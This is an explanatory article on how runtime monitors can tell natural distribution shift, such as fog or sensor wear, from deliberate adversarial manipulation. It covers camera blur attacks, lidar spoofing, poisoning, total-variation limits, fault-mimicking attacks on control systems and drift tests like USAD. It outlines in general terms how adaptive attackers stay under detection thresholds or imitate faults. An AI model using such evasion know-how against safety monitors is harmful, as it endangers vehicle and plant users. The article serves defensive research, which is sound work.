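# Telling natural distribution shift from deliberate adversarial manipulation at runtime

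## What separates natural shift from an attack, and why does it matter?

Deployed machine-learning systems regularly receive inputs unlike those their developers prepared them for. Often the cause is natural, such as a change in the weather or an aging sensor, but occasionally someone is manipulating the inputs to make the system fail. Many of these systems have a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks inputs, internal values or outputs during operation. A typical monitor can report that something has changed, but identifying the kind of change while the system is running is a separate and harder problem. This problem arises in cars, power grids, water plants and online services.

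A car's forward camera can start to deliver blurred images for many innocent reasons. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) examines how each part of a vehicle camera can fail, and several of these failures cause blur. The lens may be out of focus, or the mechanism that damps vibration may have broken. Condensation can form when the outside temperature drops sharply. Dust, rain or ice can settle on the glass, and extreme heat can dry out the lubricant of the parts that keep the picture sharp.

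An attacker can also blur a camera's image by mounting an extra lens in front of it or aiming sound at its stabiliser. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated both attacks on recorded driving data, along with smoothing filters that imitate a dirty lens, and tested five perception models that combine a camera with radar. At the lowest strength tested, simulated vertical shaking raised one model's average depth error from 2.04 to 7.16 and cut an object detector's precision score from 0.363 to 0.290, even though the radar data stayed clean. Blur like this is dangerous whether or not someone caused it deliberately, but what the operator should do afterwards depends a good deal on the cause.

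### Forms of natural shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system meets in use and the data its makers built or calibrated it on. If *X* is the inputs and *Y* is the correct answers, the training data follow a joint distribution P(*X*, *Y*). *Resilience and Security of Deep Neural Networks Against Intentional and Unintentional Perturbations* (Sayyed, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts shifts by which part of this distribution changes. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but P(*Y* | *X*), the relationship between inputs and correct answers, stays the same. For example, fog changes how a pedestrian looks, but the correct label is still "pedestrian". In *prior shift*, the mix of correct answers changes, as when a car leaves the city and encounters more animals. Categories that were not in the training data can also appear.

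*Natural shift* is distribution shift that nobody intended. It has four main sources:

- **Changed surroundings.** Fog, glare, night or a new location alter what reaches the sensor.
- **Sensor wear.** Pixels die, and salt air corrodes lenses and housings near the coast.
- **Transient faults.** A satellite positioning receiver gives bad readings inside a tunnel and recovers outside it.
- **A new population.** The sensor works, but the people or objects in front of it have changed. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a pedestrian detector that learned from summer images and now meets people in winter clothes.

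The word "natural" is slightly misleading because it covers man-made accidents as well as weather. Ceccarelli and Secci note that the laser of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light pulses, can damage a camera's image chip and leave bright lines across the picture. If the laser belongs to a passing car, the damage counts as natural. A technician's unannounced change to a camera's settings is harder to classify, because the technician intended the change but not any resulting error.

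### Forms of manipulation

*Adversarial manipulation* is a deliberate change to a system's inputs or surroundings, made to cause an error. The most precisely defined form is the small digital perturbation. Given a model *f* and an input *x* with correct answer *y*, the attacker looks for a change δ, within a size limit ε, such that *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*. The fast gradient sign method, a standard technique, computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. These changes can be too small for a person to notice.

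Physical attacks don't require access to the data stream. A *patch* is a printed pattern or sticker on a road sign, a vehicle or the road that makes a model misread or miss an object. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of autonomous vehicles. In 41 of them, the attacker altered the input to the sensor or the model, as patches do, rather than the later processing.

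*Spoofing* means feeding a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers, describes how attackers spoof lidar. They fire laser pulses that match the sensor's wavelength, pulse width and timing, and the sensor records them as reflections from an object that is not there. Forged satellite signals can similarly shift the position a receiver calculates. *Jamming* is a cruder attack that overwhelms the real signal with a strong one, so that a radar, for example, loses a vehicle in front of it.

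*Poisoning* happens earlier, in the data a system learns from. In one attack in Khan and colleagues' review, the attacker corrupts a lane detector's training data so that ordinary traffic cones later trigger an error. NIST, the US standards institute, lists poisoning separately from evasion, its term for attacks on a model already in use. The difference matters for a monitor because a poisoned model can fail on an input that looks ordinary.

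### The difference lies in the cause

The formal definition of covariate shift has no term for intent, and Sayyed and colleagues say that intentional and unintentional perturbations can both produce it. An attack differs in how the change arises. A natural disturbance δ comes from a distribution that does not depend on the model's parameters or the monitor's alarm threshold, whereas an attacker chooses δ with the system in mind. An *adaptive attacker*, who knows the monitor, chooses a δ that raises the model's error while staying under the threshold. Fog does not change in response to a better fog detector, but an attacker whose method is blocked may try another.

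Attackers vary widely in how much they use this freedom. The blur attacks that Zhou and colleagues simulated require no knowledge of the model's internals, and anyone could carry one out by smearing mud on a lens. Even then, the attacker chooses which camera to obscure and when.

The data alone may not reveal whether a shift is natural or an attack. Ceccarelli and Secci simulated a failed camera by averaging neighbouring pixels, at 25 strengths. Zhou and colleagues simulated an attacked camera with, among other filters, a Gaussian blur, which is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels. The two operations are similar, and one counts as a fault and the other as an attack only because of where the blur is said to come from. Likewise, laser light on an image chip can come from a nearby lidar or from someone trying to hide a traffic light.

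In *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) compared a pressure sensor's readings during a deliberate leak on a water-distribution test bed with another sensor's readings during a similar accidental fault. A statistical detector did not distinguish between them. Zhang and colleagues include this overlap in their scale for the intensity of sensor errors, where the lowest grade includes errors "indistinguishable from benign faults".

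An attack can sometimes still be told apart from natural shift. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), for instance, points out that blur from acoustic shaking differs in structure from ordinary defocus. But that difference is particular to one mechanism, and a monitor has to check for it specifically.

### Detection, attribution and naming a culprit

*Detection* means deciding that something abnormal is happening. *Attribution* here means deciding whether the abnormality is natural or deliberate, though in security work it often means identifying the person, group or state responsible. An operator who finds a lens glued over a camera can attribute the blur to an attack and respond without knowing who glued it there.

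Many proposed defences, including some presented as attack detectors, detect a problem without identifying its cause. *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes that a car measure the sharpness of its camera image and, if it finds blur, stop operating and tell the driver to inspect the camera. Two of the paper's three measures clearly separated the blurred region from the sharp one in an attacked image. Condensation would also lower sharpness, so the driver has to look at the lens to determine the cause. *Comparative study and enhancement of Camera Tampering Detection algorithms* (2016) has the same ambiguity, since it classes defocus of a surveillance camera as tampering but lists device damage, fog and water droplets among the causes. Statistical tests for adversarial inputs have a similar weakness, and the one in *USAD* (2026) also flags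 some harmless natural shift.

Detection is far from solved. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, asks Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) about nine crashes in reduced visibility and about an alleged failure of its driver-assistance software to detect degraded vision and warn the driver. The conditions at issue are glare, fog and airborne dust, with no attacker involved. The investigation covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

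### What a monitor can observe

Ferreira and colleagues sort external monitors, which engineers add alongside a model, by what they examine. With the blurred camera, a monitor on the *inputs* would register the loss of fine detail. One on the *internal features*, the intermediate values a neural network computes on the way to its answer, might find patterns unlike those from training. One on the *outputs* might pick up pedestrians flickering in and out of detection. All three register effects, including harmless ones. Ferreira and colleagues stress that unfamiliar data are not always dangerous, nor familiar data always safe.

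Three other kinds of evidence can bear more directly on the cause. *Time* shows whether the blur developed over weeks or appeared between two frames. *Other sensors* show whether a second camera has also blurred, or whether the radar still detects a car that the camera now misses. *Outside information* includes weather reports, maintenance records and network logs. In an example from Ahmed and colleagues, an attacker alters a sensor reading in transit at an industrial plant. A fault could equally have produced the resulting state of the plant, but the network traffic can reveal the interception.

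According to *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), operators of small-scale power equipment such as solar panels and batteries have teams of analysts who combine physical measurements with software records to find the cause of an anomaly, because anomaly detectors do not identify it. This work is slow, and a runtime monitor may have only seconds.

### Responses, and what confusion costs

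Some initial responses suit almost any cause. A car that cannot see should slow down or hand over control, whether the cause is fog or sabotage. After that, the right remedy depends on the cause, even when the cause is natural. Cleaning or heating the lens deals with dirt or ice, and a backup sensor can replace a broken one. Neither helps a detector that was never trained on images of winter coats, because the backup camera would capture the same unfamiliar coats.

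| Cause | Example | Suitable response after the first safe move |
|---|---|---|
| Changed surroundings | Fog or glare | Restrict operation until conditions improve; retrain if they recur |
| Sensor wear or damage | Corroded lens, dead pixels | Clean, recalibrate or replace the sensor |
| Transient fault | Bad position readings in a tunnel | Rely on other sensors, then resume; log the event |
| New population | Winter clothes, a new region | Collect and label new data; retrain and recalibrate |
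| Small digital perturbation | Altered pixels in the data stream | Isolate the channel that carried them; preserve the inputs; harden the model |
| Physical patch or object | Sticker on a sign, lens over a camera | Photograph it, keep the recordings, then remove it |
| Spoofing or jamming | False lidar returns, drowned radar | Isolate the affected sensor; rely on others; preserve the raw signal |
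| Poisoning | Corrupted training examples | Stop learning from the source; restore an earlier model; audit the data |

Few organisations have a way to choose between these rows. Ahmed and colleagues interviewed 19 test-bed researchers, security experts and plant engineers, and 18 had not adopted any measure for telling attacks from faults or come across a method that was even nearly robust. The sample is small and dates from 2020, but the interviews show how much the two responses differ in an industrial plant. Staff usually carry out maintenance for a suspected fault while the process keeps running, whereas a suspected attack can shut the plant for hours.

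A *false attack alarm*, a natural shift labelled as an attack, therefore leads to lost production, and Ahmed and colleagues add that it causes panic. One interviewee objected to halting an entire plant over a presumed attack when the cause could be a fault. In the car, if a monitor misclassified condensation as sabotage and cut off the camera, the vehicle would be left with sparse radar data, even though the models that Zhou and colleagues tested depend mainly on the camera. An online service that labels new customers as attackers will lock them out when it should be learning to serve them.

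A *missed attack* is an attack labelled as natural or normal. Ahsan and colleagues warn that operators who mistake a cyberattack for a fault often respond ineffectively and leave the system more vulnerable than before. Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, also call the distinction crucial for recovery. A missed attack can also lead to the loss of evidence. An engineer who thinks the lens is just dirty wipes it, clears the error code and sends the car back out, perhaps removing the only sign of tampering, and nobody opens a forensic investigation.

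The usual fixes for natural shift can also help an attacker. Recalibrating a camera around a planted lens makes the distortion part of the baseline, and raising an alarm threshold to silence a "drifting" sensor makes the next attack harder to detect. Retraining on the attacker's inputs turns an attack on one day's decisions into poisoning, which affects later decisions too. Models that adapt to incoming data while they run can learn from those inputs without an engineer's involvement, which is why *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) treats such adaptation as a new opening for attack.

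## When can the two be told apart in principle?

Some attacks are indistinguishable from natural shift, however good the monitor is. Suppose a monitor detects that a camera image is blurry and must determine whether the cause is natural or an attack. Its observation is all the data available to it, from pixel values to network logs. Natural causes produce observations with probability distribution *P* and attacks produce them with distribution *Q*, so the monitor must infer which distribution its observation came from. The more *P* and *Q* overlap, the less reliably any monitor can do this.

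### How overlap limits attribution

Statisticians often measure the difference between two distributions by their *total variation distance*. Take any set *A* of possible observations and compare how often natural causes and attacks produce something in that set. The distance is the largest gap that any choice of *A* can give:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

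A monitor's decision rule is also a set of this kind, namely the observations it labels as attacks. *P*(*A*) is then its false attack alarm rate and *Q*(*A*) is the share of attacks it catches. The gap between these rates can't exceed the largest possible gap, so

share of attacks caught ≤ false attack alarm rate + TV(*P*, *Q*).

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) uses this inequality to derive limits on detectors of AI-written essays, but the inequality holds for any decision between two distributions. If the distance is 0.3 and the operator tolerates a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor catches at most 35% of attacks.

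Some invented figures for the blurry camera show where the limit comes from:

| What the monitor sees | Share of natural cases | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Blur that built up slowly | 70% | 40% |
| Sudden blur over the whole image | 25% | 25% |
| Sudden blur with a sharp edge | 5% | 35% |

The total variation distance here is 0.3, so a monitor's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most 30 points. A monitor that labels only the last row as an attack reaches this limit, catching 35% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate. Labeling the middle row as an attack too would raise both rates by 25 points, because that row is equally likely under either cause.

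A monitor often can't reach the limit. Suppose this one can't detect the edge and records only whether the blur was slow or sudden. Sudden blur makes up 30% of natural cases and 60% of attacks, so the distance is still 0.3. But to keep false alarms to 5%, the monitor can flag only one in six sudden blurs, chosen at random, and it catches only 10% of attacks. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) notes that the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is 1 − TV. Some rule therefore always achieves the full gap, but its false alarm rate may be higher than any operator would accept.

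Engineers with recordings of both kinds can estimate the total variation distance (TV) between them by training a classifier to separate them. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, or 65% at a distance of 0.3. So if a classifier reaches 80% accuracy, the distance is at least 0.6. Poor accuracy is much weaker evidence that the distance is small, as Garland points out, because a better classifier might exist.

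### When nobody knows the distributions

In practice, natural observations don't come from a single distribution. Fog, a cracked lens and a new city each produce a different one, and the monitor may be unable to identify which applies. Garland analyses the same difficulty with students, who all write differently. Suppose 10% of them write so much like an AI system that the distance between their writing and the AI's is 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays must then falsely flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5% of all honest students, on average. If the university insists that no student faces more than a 1% risk of being falsely flagged, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written work.

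The percentages are illustrative, but the argument also applies to a camera. An operator who wants few false attack alarms in every kind of weather must accept a limit that depends on the weather most similar to the attack. Garland proposes collecting richer evidence than a single document. For a car, that could mean a weather report that rules out fog.

The attack distribution is even harder to determine, because the attacker chooses it. If both distributions were known, the best rule would use the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observation is under an attack than under a natural cause. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, object that an attacker may induce any sequence of readings, including one whose statistics change over time, so a detector that assumes particular attack statistics may miss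 other attacks. Their detector instead adds up deviations from normal behaviour, which requires no model of the attacker. However, it puts faults and attacks into one category, so it cannot distinguish between them.

### When more data helps

A monitor can usually wait for more observations. If they are independent, the total variation distance between natural shift and manipulation over the whole series is at most the sum of the distances for each observation, a standard result that *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) uses. If each of those distances is zero, so is the total, and more data won't help tell the two apart.

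When the distributions differ even slightly, evidence accumulates with more samples. Garland cites an earlier result that the number of independent samples needed for reliable detection grows as 1/δ², where δ is the distance between them for a single sample. Cutting the distance from 0.3 to 0.03 multiplies the data needed by about a hundred. Independence is hard to achieve with a camera, though, because a thousand frames through the same fogged lens are closer to one observation repeated a thousand times.

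An adaptive attacker can also change tactics as the data come in. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) models this by giving each hypothesis a set of distributions. Before each observation, an adversary who has seen all the previous ones picks a distribution from the true hypothesis's set. The probability of error still falls exponentially as the test continues, at a rate that depends on the closest pair of distributions across the two sets. *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements* (2013) had already shown that when the number of observations is fixed in advance, an adaptive adversary has no long-run advantage over one who always uses the closest pair.

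A monitor can tell natural shift from manipulation only if the set of distributions that natural shift can produce and the set that an attacker can produce do not overlap, where each set includes all mixtures of its members. If an attacker can produce even one of the natural distributions, perhaps by switching randomly between several attacks, the attacker can keep using it, and watching for longer won't help the monitor. Whether the two can be told apart therefore depends heavily on what the attacker can physically produce.

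### Roy and Dey's criterion

For some machines, engineers can work this out from the equations of motion. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, do so for linear systems, where effects add up and scale in proportion to their causes. Their model is

ẋ = *A*x + *B*u + η.

Here x is the state of the system, such as its temperatures or speeds, and ẋ is how fast the state is changing. The matrix *A* describes how the system evolves by itself, u is the controller's commands, and *B* describes how those commands affect the state. The last term, η, is an unknown disturbance that should be zero.

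An attacker who adds α to the commands causes the disturbance η = *B*α, so the attack can only push the state in directions that ordinary commands can. A fault of size f causes η = *E*f, where engineers get *E* by analyzing how the components can fail. Attribution then has two steps.

1. **Estimate the disturbance.** A filter runs a copy of the model alongside the real system and continually pushes the copy towards the measured state. Once the copy keeps up, the push it needs must match the disturbance acting on the real system. Smoothing that push gives an estimate of η.
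2. **Compare two distances.** The filter calculates how far the estimate lies from the nearest disturbance that an attack could cause, and subtracts its distance from the nearest disturbance that a fault could cause. A positive result means a fault and a negative result means an attack. Zero means that the criterion can't decide.

In Roy and Dey's example, the state has two components, with *B* = (3, 2) and *E* = (2, 5). All attacks lie on the line through the origin and (3, 2), and all faults lie on the line through the origin and (2, 5). A fault of size 1 produces η = (2, 5). Its distance from the attack line is |3×5 − 2×2|/√(3² + 2²) = 11/√13, or about 3.05, and its distance from the fault line is zero. Subtracting the second distance from the first gives +3.05. An attack of size 1 produces η = (3, 2), which is on the attack line and 11/√29, or about 2.04, from the fault line, so the same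 subtraction gives −2.04.

The two lines meet at an angle of about 35 degrees, so an estimate of the unit attack would have to be wrong by at least 1.07 to end up nearer the fault line. This margin is proportional to the size of the disturbance, so a small attack is easier to mistake for a fault. Roy and Dey's method gave the right answer in both of their simulations, one of a fault and one of an attack, but the result was not yet positive during the first 0.2 seconds of the fault because the filter was still settling.

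Now give the attacker a second command channel, one that pushes only the second component of the state, in the direction (0, 1). To copy the unit fault, the attacker sends 2/3 through the first channel and 11/3 through the second:

2/3 × (3, 2) + 11/3 × (0, 1) = (2, 5)

With any second channel that pushes in a different direction from the first, the attacker can combine the two to reach every point in the plane, including every possible fault. The test then returns zero for both a real fault and its imitation.

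Roy and Dey call this a *fault-mimicking* attack and give a formula for it, α = *B*†*E*f, where *B*† is a generalised inverse of *B*. The formula always returns an attack, but the attack copies the fault perfectly only if the fault lies within the space that attacks can reach. With the single original channel, it returns the attack (3.69, 2.46), which is 3.05 away from the fault. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) similarly proves that if the space of one fault's effects shares a direction with the space of the others, no linear combination of the measurements can isolate that fault at that moment.

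The criterion also depends on three assumptions about the situation, as well as on accurate values for *A*, *B* and *E*:

- **The sensors measure the full state.** Many plants measure only part of it, and two disturbances that differ in the unmeasured part could then look the same.
- **The sensors are honest.** An attacker who also forges the readings can hide the effect of the altered commands.
- **A fault and an attack never happen together.** In the example, a unit fault plus a unit attack gives η = (5, 7), which is 3.05 from the attack line and 2.04 from the fault line. The result is about +1.01, so the monitor reports a fault and misses the attack.

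The last assumption is the most worrying of the three, because an attacker can wait for a fault. In one common case, even one channel is enough. A failing motor pushes the system in the same direction as its commands do, so *E* and *B* point the same way.

### Faults and attacks at the same time

Altering a command in transit leaves another trace, because the command that arrives differs from the one the controller sent. Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies*, use this difference to separate faults from attacks even when both are present. They place one filter at the control centre and another at the plant, and each estimates the system's state. The control centre's filter uses the commands as sent and the sensor readings as received, while the plant's filter uses the commands as received and the readings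 as sent.

A fault affects the data at both ends equally, so the two estimates still agree. An attack on the messages makes them diverge, even if it pushes the system in the same direction as a fault. Other observers at the plant combine the difference between the estimates with the local measurements to produce four warning signals, one each for attacks on the commands, attacks on the sensor readings, actuator faults and sensor faults.

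The attacker may know every parameter of the filters, but the method requires that the attacker can't control all the channels linking the two filters, and that the tampering happens only on the network. Malware on the plant's own computer would break the second condition. The design must also satisfy several mathematical conditions. In a simulation that deliberately violated one of them, the attacker could cancel the attack's effect on the warning signal.

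Taheri and colleagues tested the method in 100 simulated runs of a small linear system with random noise. It detected 95–96% of attacks on the commands, 92–93% of actuator faults and 96% of sensor faults, regardless of which other problems were present. It detected 99% of attacks on sensor readings, but 90% when all four problems occurred together. Without false alarm rates, these figures are hard to compare with the total variation limit.

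Taheri and colleagues also used the same system to show a weakness in an older detector, published by Hoehn and Zhang in 2016. That detector varies the commands in a repeating pattern to reveal attackers who rely on knowing how the system normally behaves. When the system had an actuator fault starting at five seconds and no attack, the detector's attack signal still rose, giving a false alarm. The new method correctly identified an actuator fault. This result comes from a single simulation, run by the researchers who developed the new method.

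Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, explain that whether faults and attacks can be told apart depends on where the monitor is. At the control centre, the usual warning signal is the difference between the sensor readings and a model's prediction. Faults and attacks both add to this signal, and Li and colleagues conclude that they cannot be separated there. Data at the plant contain a second signal, the difference between the command that arrives and the command that the controller's known rule would produce. Faults do not affect this second signal, so if the reference setting is known, any change in the signal points to an attack. An earlier paper, *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems* (2024), calls the common view that faults and attacks are hard to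 separate "less convincing". That is reasonable for a monitor inside the plant with trustworthy data, but many monitors receive only data sent over the network.

Li and colleagues propose three arrangements:

- The plant looks for both faults and attacks.
- The plant looks for attacks and reports them over an encrypted link, while the control centre looks for faults.
- The control centre looks for attacks with the help of a secret adjustment that the plant makes to its commands and never transmits.

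The third has a gap because the control centre stops trying to detect attacks once the plant reports a fault. The paper calls detection after that point unrealistic and, from an engineering viewpoint, unnecessary. Detection still seems necessary, though, because an attacker could wait for a fault or cause one.

### What a strong detection claim implies

Image classifiers have no simple equations like Roy and Dey's, and the attacker can often change every pixel. Many researchers have tried to detect adversarial examples, assuming this is easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two tasks are closely linked.

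The proof is short. Take a detector that either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust at distance ε if it labels the original image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From this detector Tramèr builds a classifier that must always give a label, and that is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image, which an attacker may have altered by up to ε/2. If the detector gives a label, use it.
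2. If the detector rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds because the original image is within range and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most ε/2 from the altered one, which is at most ε/2 from the original. The image it finds is therefore within ε of the original, where the detector correctly labels every image it accepts, so the classifier's answer must be correct.

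This classifier is impractical because searching every nearby image takes far too much computation, but it is useful for checking published claims. If the claims for a detector seem to imply a classifier far better than any that exists, either the detector is an unrecognized breakthrough or the claims are wrong. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed. One was reported to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, when the best at the time reached 30%. Another was said to withstand changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit.

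According to Tramèr, such claims arise mainly because most of the detectors were tested only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones. The check applies to attribution too. A monitor that reliably labels small perturbations as attacks, without flagging ordinary images, is a robust detector in Tramèr's sense, so a claim to have built one deserves the same suspicion.

The proof doesn't rule out useful detectors. It concerns the worst alteration within a given distance, so a monitor can still catch attackers who make no effort to avoid it. An efficient detector might also exist where no efficient classifier does. Tramèr doubts that extra computation would help much, since a shortage of training data seems to be what limits robust classifiers, but this is a judgement, not part of the proof. The proof also doesn't cover patches. It relies on distances that add up in the ordinary way, but a patch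 is usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, which doesn't add up that way.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies a setting that Tramèr's proof does not cover, in which the attacker may submit any input and the defender has limited computing power. In the task it constructs, every natural input contains a visible bit, which is the correct answer, and an encrypted copy of that bit. The attacker chooses the two bits independently, and the correct answer on the attacker's inputs is the encrypted bit, so a model that reads the visible bit is wrong half the time.

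In half the attacks the two bits disagree, which never happens naturally, so the total variation distance is 0.5. Anyone with the decryption key could catch half the attacks with no false alarms. If the encryption is secure, no practical monitor without the key can do noticeably better than chance. The task is artificial, but it shows that a monitor with limited computing power can do much worse than the total variation limit allows.

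## What does a drift alarm reveal about the cause?

The limits above apply even when a monitor's engineers have examples of both natural shift and attacks. Many monitors are built without examples of either. They store a sample of normal inputs, compare recent inputs with it, and raise a *drift alarm* when the two differ too much. The alarm is good evidence that the inputs have changed, but whether it is also evidence of an attack depends on how often natural shifts set it off, which researchers have seldom measured.

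### How a two-sample test works

A drift alarm often relies on a *two-sample test*, a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The test compares a reference set, perhaps 100 images that engineers know to be clean, with a *window* of recent data, perhaps a camera's last 50 images.

The simplest tests compare one number per image, such as the model's confidence in its answer. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap, over all values, between the share of reference images below a value and the share of the window below it. If 20% of the reference images and 45% of the window have a confidence below 0.8, the gap at 0.8 is 0.25. But an image yields many such numbers, and testing each one separately requires stricter thresholds to keep false alarms down.

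The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares all the numbers at once. It uses a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two images are. A common choice gives 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they grow more different. The squared MMD is

average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the window − 2 × average similarity between the two.

Suppose these averages are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The squared MMD is then 0.8 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.3. If both sets came from the same distribution, images would resemble the other set as much as their own, and the squared MMD would be close to zero.

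It would rarely be exactly zero, because any two samples differ a little by chance. A *permutation test* finds out how much difference chance can produce:

1. Pool the 150 images and shuffle them.
2. Deal them into new sets of 100 and 50, and calculate the MMD between these.
3. Repeat many times, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the shuffles exceed.

If nothing has changed, the real window is like one more shuffle, so it crosses the threshold at most 5% of the time, whatever the images look like. That limit applies to each window, so a monitor that tests a new window every minute can still average 72 false alarms a day. The limit also assumes that the images are interchangeable. Consecutive video frames are not, so a window of them can cross the threshold more than 5% of the time even when nothing has changed.

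### Why an alarm doesn't establish an attack

When a test rejects "same distribution", chance is an unlikely explanation, but the cause could still be fog, a new camera or an attacker. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) describe a detector that tracks the share of inputs on which a model is confident and raises an alarm when that share violates a bound computed in advance. They tested it on shifts ranging from simple noise to adversarial examples, and they state that they are not concerned with characterising the type of shift.

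A detector that responds to every kind of shift is useful for detection but poor for attribution. Suppose it raises an alarm for 95% of attacks, 95% of fogged lenses and 5% of data windows in which nothing has changed. An alarm is then 19 times as probable under an attack as on unchanged data, but it is equally probable under fog. The likelihood ratio between attack and natural shift is therefore 1, and the alarm gives the operator no reason to favour either explanation. This ratio can't be calculated from the false-alarm rate that papers usually report, because that rate is measured on unchanged data.

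### USAD's two statistics

Some tests look for the kinds of change that attacks are expected to cause. The most developed example is the detector in *USAD* ("uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection"). *USAD* notes that MMD mainly compares where two sets are centred, whereas attacks may show more clearly in how the data vary. In its experiments, an MMD-based test caught 91% of windows containing 100 attacked images, but only 59% of windows containing 20. *USAD* replaces MMD with two other statistics calculated from the classifier's internal features.

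**Variance discrepancy (VD)** compares the feature spread of the reference with that of the window. With the kernel described above, the spread of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between its images. VD is the squared difference between the two spreads, so spreads of 0.30 and 0.45 give a VD of 0.0225. An attack should raise VD because altered images tend to leave the region of feature space that clean images occupy, which makes the window more scattered or, sometimes, more tightly clustered.

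**Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD)** measures instability under added noise. The detector makes 200 copies of each image, adds different random noise to each copy, and records how the features vary across the copies. It summarizes this variation in a covariance matrix for each image, which shows how much the features vary and which ones vary together. PCD then compares the matrices from the window with those from the reference, as MMD compares images. An attack should change PCD because attackers usually look for the smallest alteration that pushes an image across the classifier's decision boundary. The altered image therefore tends to be close to that boundary, where a little noise has a larger effect.

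USAD combines the two statistics, giving less weight to information they share, and sets its threshold by permutation. The researchers first checked the reasoning on artificial data, changing one property at a time. Widening the spread raised VD and left PCD at zero. Moving the points closer to the boundary, from a distance of 0.50 to 0.02, raised PCD from zero to 1.64 and barely changed VD.

On real images, the main attack was *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. The classifier was ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 4 of its 255 brightness levels. USAD caught every window of 10 attacked images, while the best MMD-based method caught 75%. USAD's detection rate fell to 82% against an adaptive attacker at the same window size.

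These statistics aren't specific to attacks. Fog could reduce the spread by making every image look alike, and because VD is squared, it doesn't show whether the spread rose or fell. A natural change that makes the classifier less certain could also bring images closer to a decision boundary and raise PCD.

### A test against natural shift

Unusually for work on adversarial detection, *USAD* directly compares an attack with a natural shift. The natural shift is CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to match CIFAR-10. The researchers drew 30 reference sets of 100 images and tested each set against 100 windows of 50 images, using VD and PCD separately.

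| Statistic | Alarms on clean CIFAR-10.1 | Alarms on PGD attacks | PGD attacks caught when CIFAR-10.1 alarms are held to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCD | 7.77% | 100% | 99.57% |
| VD | 9.75% | 100% | 99.93% |

The first two columns give the likelihood ratio, which most papers leave out. An alarm from PCD was about 13 times as likely under the attack as under the natural shift, and an alarm from VD was about 10 times as likely. Raising the threshold until only 1% of the natural windows triggered an alarm increased both ratios to about 100.

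The higher threshold works because the attacked windows had much larger discrepancies than the natural ones. In effect, the monitor classifies large shifts as attacks and small ones as natural. This rule is reasonable for CIFAR-10.1, a natural shift so mild that it raised the alarm rate only a few points above the 5% expected with no shift. But heavy fog might well produce a larger discrepancy than PGD does, and the rule would then raise a false attack alarm.

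The experiment also uses only one natural shift and one attack at one strength, and the attacker does not try to imitate natural shift. All the attacked images come from CIFAR-10 itself, so no window combines natural shift with an attack. The researchers set the 1% threshold using the CIFAR-10.1 windows, whereas an operator would have to set it before knowing which natural shift was coming. Even so, the result shows that a drift statistic can carry some information about the cause. Researchers could easily repeat the experiment with fog, blur and worn sensors.

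### When only a few inputs are attacked

An attacker doesn't have to alter every image in a window. In another *USAD* experiment, the researchers mixed attacked images with clean ones, using a stronger version of PGD that could change each pixel by up to 8 levels. The reference set stayed at 100 images. The table gives the share of windows that raised an alarm:

| Attacked share | Window of 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
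|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.839 | 0.889 | 0.928 | 0.961 |
| 5% | 0.150 | 0.273 | 0.319 | 0.366 | 0.396 |
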